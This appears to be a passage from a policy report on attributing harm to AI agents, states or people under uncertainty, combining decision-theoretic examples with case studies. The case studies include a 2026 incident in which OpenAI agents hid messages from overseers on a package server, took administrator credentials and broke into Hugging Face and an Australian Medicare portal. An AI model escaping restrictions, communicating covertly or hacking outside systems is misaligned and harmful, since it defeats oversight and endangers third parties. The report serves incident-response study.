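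Counting conflicts also ignores their strength. Suppose one explanation has two mild conflicts, each reducing its odds by a fifth, and another has a single conflict that divides its odds by 20. The first has more conflicts but keeps 64% of its original odds, while the second keeps 5%. The table also leaves out prior probabilities and unlisted explanations, so it can't produce the probability that an action threshold requires.

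The table also doesn't show which rows depend on the same source. In an AI incident, five rows might all come from the developer's logs, and all five could be wrong if an agent had altered those logs. Investigators should therefore repeat the sixth step with whole groups of evidence, removing everything from the developer, then everything from the victim, and see which explanation still has the fewest serious conflicts with the remaining evidence.

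## What it costs to blame the wrong source

Investigators may compare every explanation carefully and still be left with two or three that fit. Officials who can't wait must then choose a response without knowing which one is true. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a tabletop exercise, Robot Insurgency, that put people in this position. RAND ran it four times in 2025, with different players each time.

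The players took the roles of the senior US officials who advise the president in a national security crisis. They learned that a cyberattack had struck driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and that 26 people had died in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. After the players recommended a response, the story moved forward a week. They received confirmation that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through networks around the world and were taking control of factories, for reasons nobody knew.

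In the first half, the players wanted very different things depending on whom they suspected. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to quickly pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had launched it, the players wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If the culprit was a rogue AI, meaning one nobody controlled, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

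The United States could hardly do all of this at once, because a government that sees American forces mobilising against it is unlikely to give American officials access to its networks. The order also matters, because a president who mobilised in the first week would have to ask the country he had just threatened for help in the second.

The exercise is weak evidence of what a real government would do. Each run lasted two hours, and of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts and only 17 were current or former officials. Smith and colleagues drew their findings from notes of the discussions and did not measure how many people favoured each response. Nobody played China, so the players never found out how it would react. The scenario also supplied a definite answer after a week, which a real investigation might not. But the conflict between the responses follows from what each requires of China,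 so it doesn't depend on the number of players.

### Choosing among several suspects

The action threshold described earlier applies to a choice between acting against one suspect and not acting. With several suspects, officials can instead estimate the loss from each action under each explanation, then average those losses, weighted by the probability of each explanation. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a state launched an attack, a 35% chance that a rogue AI did, and a 25% chance that something else did. These probabilities and the losses below are invented.

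| Action | Loss if a state did it | Loss if a rogue AI did it | Loss if another source did it | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilise against the state | 20 | 100 | 60 | 58 |
| Cooperate with the state | 80 | 15 | 40 | 47.25 |
| Take attribution-agnostic action | 45 | 35 | 40 | 40.25 |

The expected loss from mobilising against the state, for example, is 0.40 × 20 + 0.35 × 100 + 0.25 × 60 = 58. This is the highest expected loss of the three actions, even though the state is the most likely suspect. More than half of it comes from the 0.35 chance that the source is a rogue AI, which would be spreading while the officials mobilised.

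The best choice is the attribution-agnostic action, because it is never disastrous. This is a protective step worth taking whoever is responsible, such as hardening the defences of power stations. Officials who knew the source would never need to choose it. Mobilising would be better if the source were the state, cooperating would be better if it were a rogue AI, and cooperating would be just as good for any other source.

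That result doesn't require precise probabilities. If the chance of another source is still 25%, the agnostic action is best when the chance that the state did it is between about 27% and 60%. Below that range cooperation is best, and above it mobilisation is. The result does require the agnostic action to be reasonably effective. If that action's losses were 60, 50 and 55, its expected loss would be 55.25, and the officials should cooperate with the state even though it would still be their main suspect.

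### What makes up the loss

The loss from blaming the wrong source combines several harms, which differ according to who gets the blame.

| Harm | If officials wrongly blame a state | If officials wrongly blame an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The real source continues | Agents spread while the government prepares for war | Human attackers keep their access and switch to another tool |
| An innocent party pays | Sanctions impoverish people who had no part in the attack | The developer loses customers, and its staff face accusations |
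| Useful systems stop | Governments cut shared networks and trade | Hospitals and network defenders lose a tool they rely on |
| A conflict starts | The state retaliates | A foreign government treats the shutdown of its systems as an attack |
| Later warnings lose credibility | Allies doubt the next accusation | Operators ignore the next order to shut down |

It is easy to count the harm from the real source twice, because that source would also continue if nobody acted. Only the extra harm should count against a false attribution, such as harm that occurs because investigators stop looking for another source.

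Stopping useful systems can also make the crisis harder to end. Some of RAND's players thought civilians might have to destroy machines that the rogue agents could use, but others objected that the country might need those machines to recover. In all four runs, some players expected to need AI to defend against AI-enabled attacks, so a government that switched off a model that wasn't responsible could weaken its own defenses.

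### Solar Sunrise

In February 1998, intruders broke into at least 11 unclassified US military computer systems, in a case officials called Solar Sunrise. According to the National Security Archive (2023), officials suspected Iraq because the United States was sending troops to the Persian Gulf for a possible attack on Iraq, and the intruders had got into systems the military used for logistics and accounting. Investigators also traced some of the traffic to Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of the few gateways into Iraq.

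After three weeks, they identified the intruders as two teenagers in Cloverdale, California, and an older Israeli teenager who was guiding them.

The route through the Emirates was weaker evidence than it looked. Intruders often hide their location by going through a series of other people's computers, and investigators notice the most alarming one. If an intruder uses ten such computers, and each has a 5% chance of being somewhere that would worry the Pentagon (invented figures), there is about a 40% chance that at least one is in such a place. The timing was also poor evidence, because people try to break into military networks in quiet months too.

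The greatest danger was a conflict with Iraq. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) says that the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. It does not explain what the team's orders were, and the National Security Archive does not mention the team. Officials were more careful in public, saying they had no evidence that the intruders were trying to disrupt the Gulf deployments (Democracy Now!, *Hackers Mount Electronic Assault on U.S. Military Computer Systems*, 1998). But the United States already had other reasons to attack Iraq, and a false attribution might have been enough to make it do so.

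The real intruders remained active for most of the month, but the investigators limited the damage while they looked for them. The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security* describes how investigators kept the intruders out of new sites without alerting them, steered them towards computers they had already broken into, and fed them worthless files. These measures would have worked just as well against Iraqi officers. There is little sign that the mistake made later warnings less credible. In May 1998, the Clinton administration authorised the FBI to expand its small unit for such threats into a national centre.

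### Steven Hatfill

In August 2002, Attorney General John Ashcroft publicly named Steven Hatfill, a former army scientist, as a "person of interest" in the anthrax investigation (ABC News, *DOJ Settles Hatfill Suit for $5.8 Million*, 2008). The phrase did not indicate how likely he was to be guilty, and many people probably took it as an accusation.

The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) lists what made Hatfill look suspicious. He had worked from 1997 to 1999 at the army institute USAMRIID, where he had almost unrestricted access to the Ames strain. He seemed to know how to spread anthrax by post. In 2001 he filled several prescriptions for Cipro, then the only approved drug for inhaled anthrax. But biodefence researchers often devised such attacks for training exercises, and Hatfill had a persistent infection that Cipro could treat.

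Investigators who examine enough people will find some who look guilty by coincidence. In this case they scrutinised more than 1,000. Suppose they look for three independent suspicious features, each found in a tenth of the innocent people on such a list. On average, one innocent person in 1,000 will have all three. Even if the culprit is on the list and has all three, a person who matches is only about 50% likely to be guilty. Among scientists in the same field, the features would tend to occur together, so more innocent people would match.

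Hatfill never had access to the rooms where USAMRIID kept RMR-1029, the flask to which the FBI later traced the spores, but he was under public suspicion for six years. In June 2008, the government settled his lawsuit for $2.825 million and an annuity of $150,000 a year, without admitting a violation (Department of Justice, *Statement of Brian Roehrkasse, Director of Public Affairs, on Department’s Settlement*, 2008). That August, the US attorney in Washington stated in a letter that Hatfill "was not involved in the anthrax mailings" (UPI, 2008).

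It is harder to say how much the suspicion of Hatfill helped the real culprit. The Los Angeles Times found that FBI agents had chafed at their supervisors' "obsession" with Hatfill. According to a PBS timeline, agents did not search the home of Bruce Ivins, whom they eventually blamed, until November 2007, and he was still at work when they interviewed him that day. If Ivins was guilty, he kept his job for six years after the last known letters were sent in October 2001. But the genetic tests that led investigators to his flask also took years to develop, so they might not have reached him much sooner if they had never suspected Hatfill.

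Investigating Hatfill was reasonable, but naming him publicly was a mistake because it did him great harm and gave the public almost no protection. To illustrate with invented figures, if a private inquiry does 1 unit of harm to an innocent suspect and brings 50 units of benefit when the suspect is guilty, it is justified once the probability of guilt exceeds about 2%. A public accusation that does 20 units of harm and brings 2 units of benefit requires a probability above about 91%. A regulator can likewise ask for a model's logs on slight suspicion without announcing which model it suspects.

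### How suspicion protects other attackers

The harms so far come from a single mistake. If officials tend to suspect the same party each time, other attackers can take advantage.

Baliga and colleagues analyse this with a mathematical model of one defender and several possible attackers. At most one attacker at a time gets an opportunity to attack. The defender then sees a signal, such as the location of a server or the style of some code, and decides whether to retaliate and against whom. The signal may point to the wrong attacker, or the defender may see nothing. An attacker with an opportunity attacks when its gain exceeds the extra risk of retaliation.

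The defender gains *y* by retaliating against the right attacker and loses 1 − *y* by retaliating against the wrong one, so it retaliates only when its confidence that it has identified the right attacker exceeds 1 − *y*.

The probability that a suspect is guilty depends on both the signal and how often each suspect attacks. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, it looks more suspicious after every signal, and all the others look less suspicious. The others then face less retaliation and attack more often. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky conclude that a country cannot deter its enemies one at a time. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, they apply this to US policy, warning that focusing only on China and Russia tempts other adversaries to be more aggressive and risks retaliation against the wrong party.

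In one hypothetical example, Iran will retaliate only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. Israel takes 80% of its opportunities to attack, and Saudi Arabia takes 50%. When an attack looks Israeli, Iran is 76% sure that it is, which is just enough to retaliate. Iran then starts detecting Israeli attacks that it used to miss, but these look Saudi. It is no longer sure enough about attacks that look Saudi, so it stops retaliating for those, and Saudi Arabia starts to attack at every opportunity. Some Saudi attacks look Israeli, so Iran is no longer sure enough about attacks that look Israeli either. It stops retaliating altogether, and both countries attack whenever they can, so Iran's better detection leaves it facing more attacks.

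Even a clue that always identifies the right attacker can make an attack more likely. Suppose the United States discovers a piece of code that only North Korea uses, but can find it in only a quarter of North Korean attacks. When the code is missing, American officials are more inclined to suspect a false alarm. In Baliga and colleagues' example, this raises the probability of a North Korean attack from one quarter to one third. A method of recognising a particular AI system could have the same effect if it is accurate when it finds a match but often misses one.

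The analysis also raises a difficulty for mild responses such as a brief pause. Giving a defender a weaker weapon can undermine deterrence, because a defender who is unsure may use it instead of a stronger one. This is a problem only if officials would otherwise have done something harsher, since a pause doesn't weaken deterrence if they would have done nothing.

### Would blaming AI protect human attackers?

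Baliga and colleagues wrote about governments that fear retaliation. An AI agent may not fear anything, but people who fear retaliation could still use one to hide their role.

Suppose criminal gangs and uncontrolled agents attack hospitals in ways that look identical, and the police open a criminal investigation only if a person is at least 60% likely to have directed the attack. If gangs carry out 30 attacks a year and uncontrolled agents carry out 10, the probability is 75% and the police investigate. If the agents' attacks rise to 30, it falls to 50% and the police stop. The gangs could then increase their own attacks to almost 45 a year before the police started again. (All these figures are invented.)

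In that example, the police revise their suspicions as the gangs become more active. A habit of blaming AI would be worse, because the police would record the extra attacks as more malfunctions and never investigate them. Baliga and colleagues note that if a defender assumed every attack came from one attacker, another could attack with impunity.

The Stuxnet computer worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility for more than a year, while the Iranians thought the cause was faulty parts, incompetent engineers or a domestic saboteur. Outside researchers eventually found the worm. As AI systems become less predictable, "the AI malfunctioned" could become an equally convenient explanation, and an attacker could encourage it by planting evidence. The analysis suggests that attackers gain most by mimicking a party that is already aggressive and easy to recognise, so a model with a bad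 reputation and a distinctive style would be the best one to imitate.

Blaming an AI system protects human attackers only if investigators stop there. An agent usually has an operator, and if investigators go on to ask who gave the agent its task and passwords, blaming it does little to protect a gang that used it.

### Would blaming people hide AI failures?

Habitually assuming that a malicious person is responsible could hide faults in AI systems. Hugging Face first guessed that the July 2026 intrusion involved a jailbroken model or an open-weight one, and both guesses suggested a malicious outsider. If OpenAI had not recognised that its own agents were responsible, the police might have spent months looking for a criminal while the company kept testing the same models in the same way.

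People who work in security are used to looking for an enemy. In 2018, the Democratic National Committee told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt to get into its voter database. In fact, hackers hired by the party's Michigan branch were simulating a Russian attack. The intrusion at Hugging Face also began as a test, but that test had got out of control.

Wrongly blaming people can also make investigators more likely to repeat the mistake, because they take their prior probabilities from the record of past cases. Suppose uncontrolled AI agents cause 20 of every 100 serious intrusions, but investigators attribute only five to agents and blame people for the other 95. If they then find evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of an uncontrolled agent, their prior of 5% will give them a probability of 30%, whereas the correct prior of 20% would give 67%. They may therefore blame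 a person again, and the record will continue to make AI systems look safer than they are.

Keeping unsolved cases separate would help counter both habits. If investigators had traced five of 100 intrusions to uncontrolled agents and 55 to people, and left 40 unresolved, the agents' true share could be anywhere from 5% to 45%. The same evidence would give a probability between 30% and 87% that an agent was responsible. That range is uncomfortably wide, but a narrower one would depend on assigning the 40 unsolved cases to whichever culprit investigators already expected.

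## What it costs to wait for more evidence

Leaving a case unsolved avoids a false attribution, but whoever caused the harm can go on causing it. Officials who want more evidence before they act should be able to say which result would change their decision. They also need to weigh the benefit of a better decision against the harm the delay allows.

### The value of information

Evidence isn't worth a delay if it wouldn't change the decision. Suppose there is a 47% chance that a model is behind an attack, and a pause is justified above 2%, as in the earlier examples. Another day's work might turn up evidence that is eight times as probable if the model is innocent as if it is responsible. That would lower the probability only to 10%, so officials should order the pause without waiting for it. They might still want the evidence before doing anything harsher.

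If evidence could change a decision, its value is the expected loss from the best choice made without it, minus the expected loss from the best choice made with it. Decision theorists call this difference the value of information.

Suppose there is a 0.3 probability that a suspected system is responsible for a threat, a wrongful shutdown would do 20 units of harm, and a decisive test is available. Shutting the system down now would do an expected 0.7 × 20 = 14 units of harm. An immediate test result would let officials avoid this harm by shutting the system down only if it is responsible. They should therefore wait for the result if the delay would do less than 14 units of expected harm.

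Suppose a guilty system does extra damage of 10(2^*t* − 1) in *t* days. The expected cost of waiting is 0.3 times that figure.

| Days until the result | Extra damage if the system is guilty | Expected cost of waiting | Probability of guilt above which acting now is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 67% |
| 2 | 30 | 9 | 40% |
| 3 | 70 | 21 | 22% |
| 4 | 150 | 45 | 12% |

A two-day test is worth waiting for because 9 is less than 14, but a three-day test is not because 21 is more than 14. The two figures are equal at about two and a half days. The last column shows that the stronger the suspicion, the less time officials can justify waiting. At a probability of 45%, even the two-day test would take too long.

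The calculation assumes that running the test causes no loss, that the test is never wrong, and that officials act as soon as they have the result. It also assumes that a correct shutdown causes no loss and stops the damage at once, and that a wrongful one causes a loss of 20 however long it lasts. It leaves out damage already done, which no decision can undo, and assumes that officials can do nothing useful while they wait.

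The result is sensitive to some of these assumptions. Suppose the two-day test gives the wrong answer one time in ten, and a guilty system that it clears does another 100 units of damage. Wrongful shutdowns then add 0.7 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.4 units of expected damage, and wrongly cleared systems add 0.3 × 0.1 × 100 = 3. With the 9 from the delay, the total is 13.4, so waiting is barely better than acting now. But if officials could suspend the system during the test, and this did 2 units of damage a day to innocent users, the expected damage with a perfect test would be only 0.7 × 4 = 2.8.

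### Wald's sequential test

Evidence usually arrives in pieces, and after each piece investigators have to decide whether to wait for more. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out a method for making this decision during the Second World War, when American researchers wanted to test munitions without firing more rounds than necessary.

Investigators first choose the error rates they will tolerate. Let *a* be the rate of false attribution and *b* the rate of missed attribution, here meaning that they clear a system that was responsible. They start with a ratio of 1 and multiply it by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence. They blame the system if the running total reaches the upper bound, clear it if the total falls to the lower bound, and otherwise keep looking. For 1% false attribution and 5% missed attribution, the bounds are:

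upper bound = (1 − *b*) / *a* = 0.95 / 0.01 = 95

lower bound = *b* / (1 − *a*) = 0.05 / 0.99 ≈ 0.051

Blaming the system requires evidence that is 95 times as probable if the system was responsible as if it was not. Clearing it requires evidence that is about 20 times as probable if the system was not responsible as if it was. These thresholds are approximate, but if the likelihood ratios are right, the true rates of wrongly blaming and wrongly clearing the system cannot exceed about 1.05% and 5.05%, respectively.

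For example, suppose an attacker has broken into many computers, and investigators search them one at a time for a distinctive sequence of commands. In this invented example, they would find it on 80% of the computers if model X was responsible and on 10% if it was not. Each match multiplies the total by 8 (0.8/0.1), and each non-match multiplies it by about 0.22 (0.2/0.9). Three matches in a row take the total to 512, and the investigators blame X. Two non-matches in a row take it to 0.049, and they clear X. If they find two matches, a non-match and another match, the total goes from 8 to 64, then 14, then 114, and they stop and blame X. On average they would search about four computers if X was responsible and about three if it was not. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that, for independent evidence of this kind, no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

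The bounds don't depend on the prior probability that X was responsible. If that probability was 1%, evidence that just reaches the upper bound raises it to only 49%. The test also counts searching a computer the same whether it takes a minute or a week, so investigators still have to weigh the value of the next search against the harm that X might do before they finish it.

The error rates hold only if each search provides independent evidence. Suppose the attacker ran the same script everywhere, so that the sequence is either on all the computers or on none. An attack that did not involve X then has a 10% chance of matching on every computer, and the investigators would wrongly blame X ten times as often as they intended.

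An adversary who adapts to the test can cause more errors. If 30% of other attackers planted the sequence on every computer they entered, investigators who didn't allow for this would wrongly blame X in at least 30% of attacks by others. An attacker who did use X could try to make sure investigators searched two clean computers first, which would be enough to clear X. Choosing the computers at random would make that harder. Investigators can also include planting in their likelihood ratios, but the attacker may then change tactics again, and the test can't correct for a change nobody has noticed.

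### Warning signs before the Hugging Face intrusion

Well before its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI had evidence that they were escaping their restrictions. Its August report gives the dates of the events, most of which involve Artifactory, the service that supplied the agents with software packages.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw or did at the time | What became clear later |
|---|---|---|
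| 12–13 May | The report mentions nobody who noticed anything | An agent had left a note in Artifactory asking for a missing file, and others had begun to leave notes of their own |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | Agents had reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, partly by using information from the board |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to agents taking the ExploitGym test, which were using Artifactory as a message board and a route through the network | Agents had obtained administrator credentials for Artifactory the day before |
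| 5 July | After an outage, staff found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken control of Artifactory | The agents had been able to run commands on it since late June |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resumed, after staff had rebuilt Artifactory and blocked the known weaknesses | Artifactory had other flaws, and some agents came from a model that had trained while the board and the internet access existed |

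On 27 June, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, the company took Artifactory offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The repairs seemed to work at first, since three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July. But just after midnight UTC on 8 July, the agents reached the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. Once they were running commands on a Hugging Face machine on 11 July, they gained administrator-level control across several groups of its servers in less than 13 hours.

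By 27 June, the staff had already traced the activity to OpenAI's own agents, so the difficulty was knowing how far the agents would go, not attribution. OpenAI calls the intrusion the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, so the staff had no earlier case to learn from. Nobody could have been expected to predict that Hugging Face would be the target.

OpenAI already had some of the missing evidence. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or understand why the communication between agents mattered. Yet one team had seen the board in May, and the staff who responded on 27 June had recognised it too. Asking them would presumably have taken hours at most, so it would have been worth briefly delaying almost any decision to get this evidence.

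Accounts of early July differ. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, relied on a report of OpenAI's Black Hat talk and wrote that the company had discovered the messages and shut the operation down. OpenAI later described the loss of the board as a side effect of rebuilding Artifactory. If the later account is right, the leaders let the evaluations restart without knowing what the repair had erased.

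Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. But a reader who knows about the breach will find the alert of 27 June more alarming than it looked that day. A fair judgment of the decision depends on how often such alerts precede an intrusion. Suppose pausing for a day does 1 unit of harm and would prevent an intrusion that does 500. If one alert in 50 precedes such an intrusion, a pause prevents 10 units of harm on average, and the staff should have ordered it even though 49 of 50 pauses would be needless. If only one in 1,000 does, a pause prevents 0.5 units on average, and letting the test run was reasonable despite what followed.

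The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to defend, because the evaluations were already off. On 27 June, waiting for more evidence meant letting the agents carry on. On 7 July, it would have meant keeping them idle while someone tried to break the repairs. Suppose there was a 5% chance that the repairs would fail, that failure would cost 100, and that three days of checking would cost 3 in lost research and certainly find the problem. The checks would have saved 5 on average, so they would have been worth the delay. (These figures are invented too.)

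OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they receive one of the most serious alerts and can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false positive. This rule would probably have stopped the test on 27 June if the alert had counted as serious enough, because the alert was correct and staff had only judged it unimportant. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim deserves some caution because the company improved its monitoring by studying this incident.

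Delay after the intrusion also caused harm. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, without knowing who was responsible. Its investigators lost some time because commercial AI models refused to analyse logs containing real attack commands, so the investigators used an open-weight Chinese model instead. OpenAI had not yet recognised its role, and its agents kept attacking the company's internal systems until 19 July. According to Axios, the agents could read 956 stored secrets there.

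### The Medicare portal

Another OpenAI agent had already broken into an Australian government website, and that case took much longer to become known. In June 2026, the company asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. When the agent couldn't find the answer, it discovered a way to run commands on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal for data from Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) describes the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

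Documents tabled in the Australian parliament show the delays in recording, reporting and confirming the Medicare incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the access to the early morning of 19 June in Australia, 18 June in the United States. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during the review of past activity that followed the Hugging Face intrusion. On 10 September, the company emailed a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The agency's staff noticed the email the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office first heard of the incident nine days after the email.

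The notice came 84 days after the access, but for most of that time OpenAI's security team didn't know there was anything to investigate. Only the 29 days after 12 August count as waiting for more evidence. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed that gap to "validating and investigating the facts".

Checking had some value. The same review found activity on three other Australian sites, and the material downloaded from one of them appears to have been public, so a hasty warning might have caused needless alarm. But a website's owner can deal with a needless warning in a day or two, and only the owner can repair a real flaw. Suppose there was an even chance that the problem was real, a needless warning would do 1 unit of harm, and each day with a real flaw unrepaired would do 0.5 units. The expected harm would be 0.5 units from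 warning at once and 7.25 from waiting 29 days.

The notice was still inaccurate after the extra month. The email said that OpenAI had found no evidence that credentials were accessed. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces a later statement in which the company lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. A short warning in August, followed by corrections, would have been more useful to Services Australia.

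The damage may have been small. Australia's defence minister said the portal held no individual claims or medical histories, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Still, the flaw stayed open for almost three months, and anyone else who found it could have used it without a password.

Australia could not have relied on better evidence turning up by itself. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. He also said that OpenAI had learned it was "better to inform even with partial information". Much faster notice was evidently possible, because the company had told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours the week before, according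 to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*.

Early warnings could overwhelm the people who receive them. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations, and it spends over $500,000 a day using its models to search old records for similar incidents. Services Australia's tip-off address also attracts hoaxes, and Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that staff checked it only once a day. These are good reasons to agree on a direct contact in advance. Publicity about an unrepaired flaw helps other attackers, which can be a good reason to delay telling the public, but not to delay a private message to the website's owner.

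### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

The best-known argument for patience comes from the Cold War. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre south of Moscow when a satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and soon afterwards four more. Relations were very tense because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov's job was to report any attack to his superiors, but he told them that the system had malfunctioned. No missiles arrived, and investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

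In later interviews, Petrov gave several reasons. He thought the United States would begin a nuclear war with hundreds of missiles, not five. The satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it, and the ground radars had detected nothing. The small number of missiles was strong evidence of a false alarm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a false alarm was 100 times as likely as a real attack, and that 90% of false alarms but only 1% of real attacks would show so few missiles. Seeing only five would then lower the chance that the attack was real from about 1% to about 0.01%.

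Petrov himself recalled being far less sure, putting the odds at about even. But even a 50% chance would not have justified a nuclear strike. A strike in response to a false alarm would have started a war that killed millions. If the attack was real, a strike would not have saved the cities the missiles were about to hit. In terms of the action threshold, *C* was enormous and *B* was much smaller, so the probability had to be very high. That reasoning is weaker if the Soviet leaders expected the first missiles to destroy their own weapons, because waiting could then have left them unable to retaliate.

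Petrov made a judgement within minutes rather than waiting, and it allowed everyone else to wait. Missiles from the United States would have taken about half an hour to arrive, and ground radar would have detected real ones before they landed.

Nobody knows what would have happened if Stanislav Petrov had reported an attack, though popular accounts often credit him with preventing a nuclear war. He could not launch anything himself, and his superiors would probably have looked for confirmation before launching. People also remember his decision because the alarm was false. Had the missiles been real, the same reasoning would look like a disastrous failure to pass on a warning.

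### When waiting helps

Solar Sunrise, the 1998 intrusion that American officials first suspected was Iraqi, makes a useful fourth case.

| Case | How quickly harm could follow | Could anyone reverse the action under consideration? | Was better evidence on its way? | Effect of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov's alarm | In about half an hour | No, a nuclear strike is final | Yes, from ground radar within minutes | Helped |
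| Solar Sunrise | Over weeks, while the intruders stayed active | No, if officials had attacked Iraq | Yes, investigators were tracing the intruders | Helped |
| OpenAI's alert of 27 June | Within hours, once agents were inside a network | Yes, staff could have restarted the test | Some was already in the company, but the leaders did not have it | Hurt |
| OpenAI's notice to Australia | At any time, if someone else found the flaw | Mostly, because OpenAI could have corrected a mistaken warning | Yes, but it was unlikely to remove the need for a warning | Hurt |

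The speed of the harm doesn't by itself explain when waiting helped, because it helped Petrov, who faced the fastest harm of the four. Waiting helped when the action was irreversible and evidence that could show it was unwarranted was already on its way. It hurt when a cautious step would have been easy to undo. Four well-known cases can't establish a rule, especially since people remember them for how they ended, but the pattern fits the calculation. Faster harm makes each day's delay more damaging, an irreversible action makes a mistake more serious, and evidence that never arrives can't improve the decision.

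Waiting for evidence that arrives late can be worse than acting without it. In the invented case at the start, suppose officials wait two days for the test, at an expected cost of 9, and then hear that it will take one more day. They can no longer avoid the 9, and another day would cost 0.3 × (70 − 30) = 12, which is less than the 14 for an immediate shutdown, so they should wait again. If the result is still missing after the third day, a fourth would cost 24, and they should shut the system down. Each decision was reasonable when they made it, but the total expected cost is 9 + 12 + 14 = 35, two and a half times the cost of acting at the start. Officials should therefore ask how likely a test is to overrun before they agree to wait for it. If there is an even chance that the two-day test will take three days, the expected cost of waiting is 15, and they should act now.

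## Matching the action to the strength of the evidence

A late test result does less damage if officials use the wait for steps that don't depend on it. They can save the logs, warn the next likely victims and close the flaw the attackers used, all without knowing who the attackers are. Officials therefore have more options than shutting a system down or waiting, and they can rank those options before an emergency.

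The table lists actions by how much damage they would do if mistaken, from least to most. It is a proposal, and nobody has tried it as a whole.

| Action | Evidence that should suffice | Who should review it | What should end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve records | Any specific reason to think an AI system may be involved | The company's legal or security staff, within days | The inquiry closes and everyone with a claim has had time to copy what they need |
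| Notify those at risk | A credible sign that the recipient is exposed, whatever the source | Nobody beforehand, a senior person afterwards | The recipient fixes the problem, or the sender withdraws the warning |
| Take attribution-agnostic steps | Good evidence of the threat, and none about its source | Whoever runs the protected system | Someone closes the flaw, or the step starts to cost more than it saves |
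| Restrict or pause the suspected model | Some evidence linking this model to the event: about 2% for a cheap one-day pause, more for a longer or wider one | Someone outside the team that ordered it, within a day | The probability falls below the threshold, a repair passes its tests, or the order expires |
| Name the model publicly | About 90%, unless people need the name to protect themselves | A person who has seen the evidence and heard the accused party's reply | A correction as prominent as the accusation |
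| Act irreversibly or against another state | A probability above the threshold for that action (80% in the earlier strike example), and independent sources of evidence specific to the event | The head of government, with advisers assigned to argue for other suspects | Nothing can end it afterwards, so officials must decide beforehand which finding would call it off |

The percentages come from the threshold formula and the invented figures in earlier examples, so a real plan would need its own percentages. Naming has a higher threshold than the strike because a public accusation often prevents very little harm.

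Some of this comes from published work. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes steps of increasing severity, each of which needs approval at a higher level and stays in place until someone verifies that the threat is over. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Congress has not passed, includes record preservation, user notification and several restrictions short of a shutdown. The requirement for independent sources follows Sardianos and colleagues. This report adds the evidence standards for the first five actions, the time limits for review and the expiry dates.

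### Steps that need no suspect

Preserving records comes first because stopping an agent can destroy the evidence of why it acted. Investigators need the logs and transcripts, the exact checkpoint, the harness and the operator's instructions. If OpenAI's staff had wiped the agents' outside account instead of preserving its files, they might not have found the credentials that connected the two incidents.

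The bill would require a company to preserve a model's weights and activity records only after officials had ordered it to act, which may be too late to save the shortest-lived evidence. Deleting a dangerous model should require the strongest evidence, because nobody can test the model afterward. Instead of deleting the research model, OpenAI moved its checkpoints into restricted storage and removed the copies its researchers had been using.

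A warning doesn't have to identify who is responsible. On 6 July, OpenAI told JFrog, the company that develops Artifactory, about a flaw that OpenAI's agents had exploited. JFrog could start fixing the flaw without knowing which agent had found it, or even that an agent had.

Steps that don't depend on attribution work the same way. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. Later that day they cut the affected research environment off from outside networks. These steps would have hindered a human intruder too.

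Such steps still do some harm, and officials can apply the threshold formula to them by letting *p* be the probability that the threat is real. If disconnecting a hospital's records would do 5 units of harm during a false alarm and bring a net gain of 45 during a real attack (invented figures), it is worthwhile when *p* is above 10%. The hospital's managers don't need to identify a suspect to make this decision, but they do need to know how likely an attack is.

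### Restricting a model

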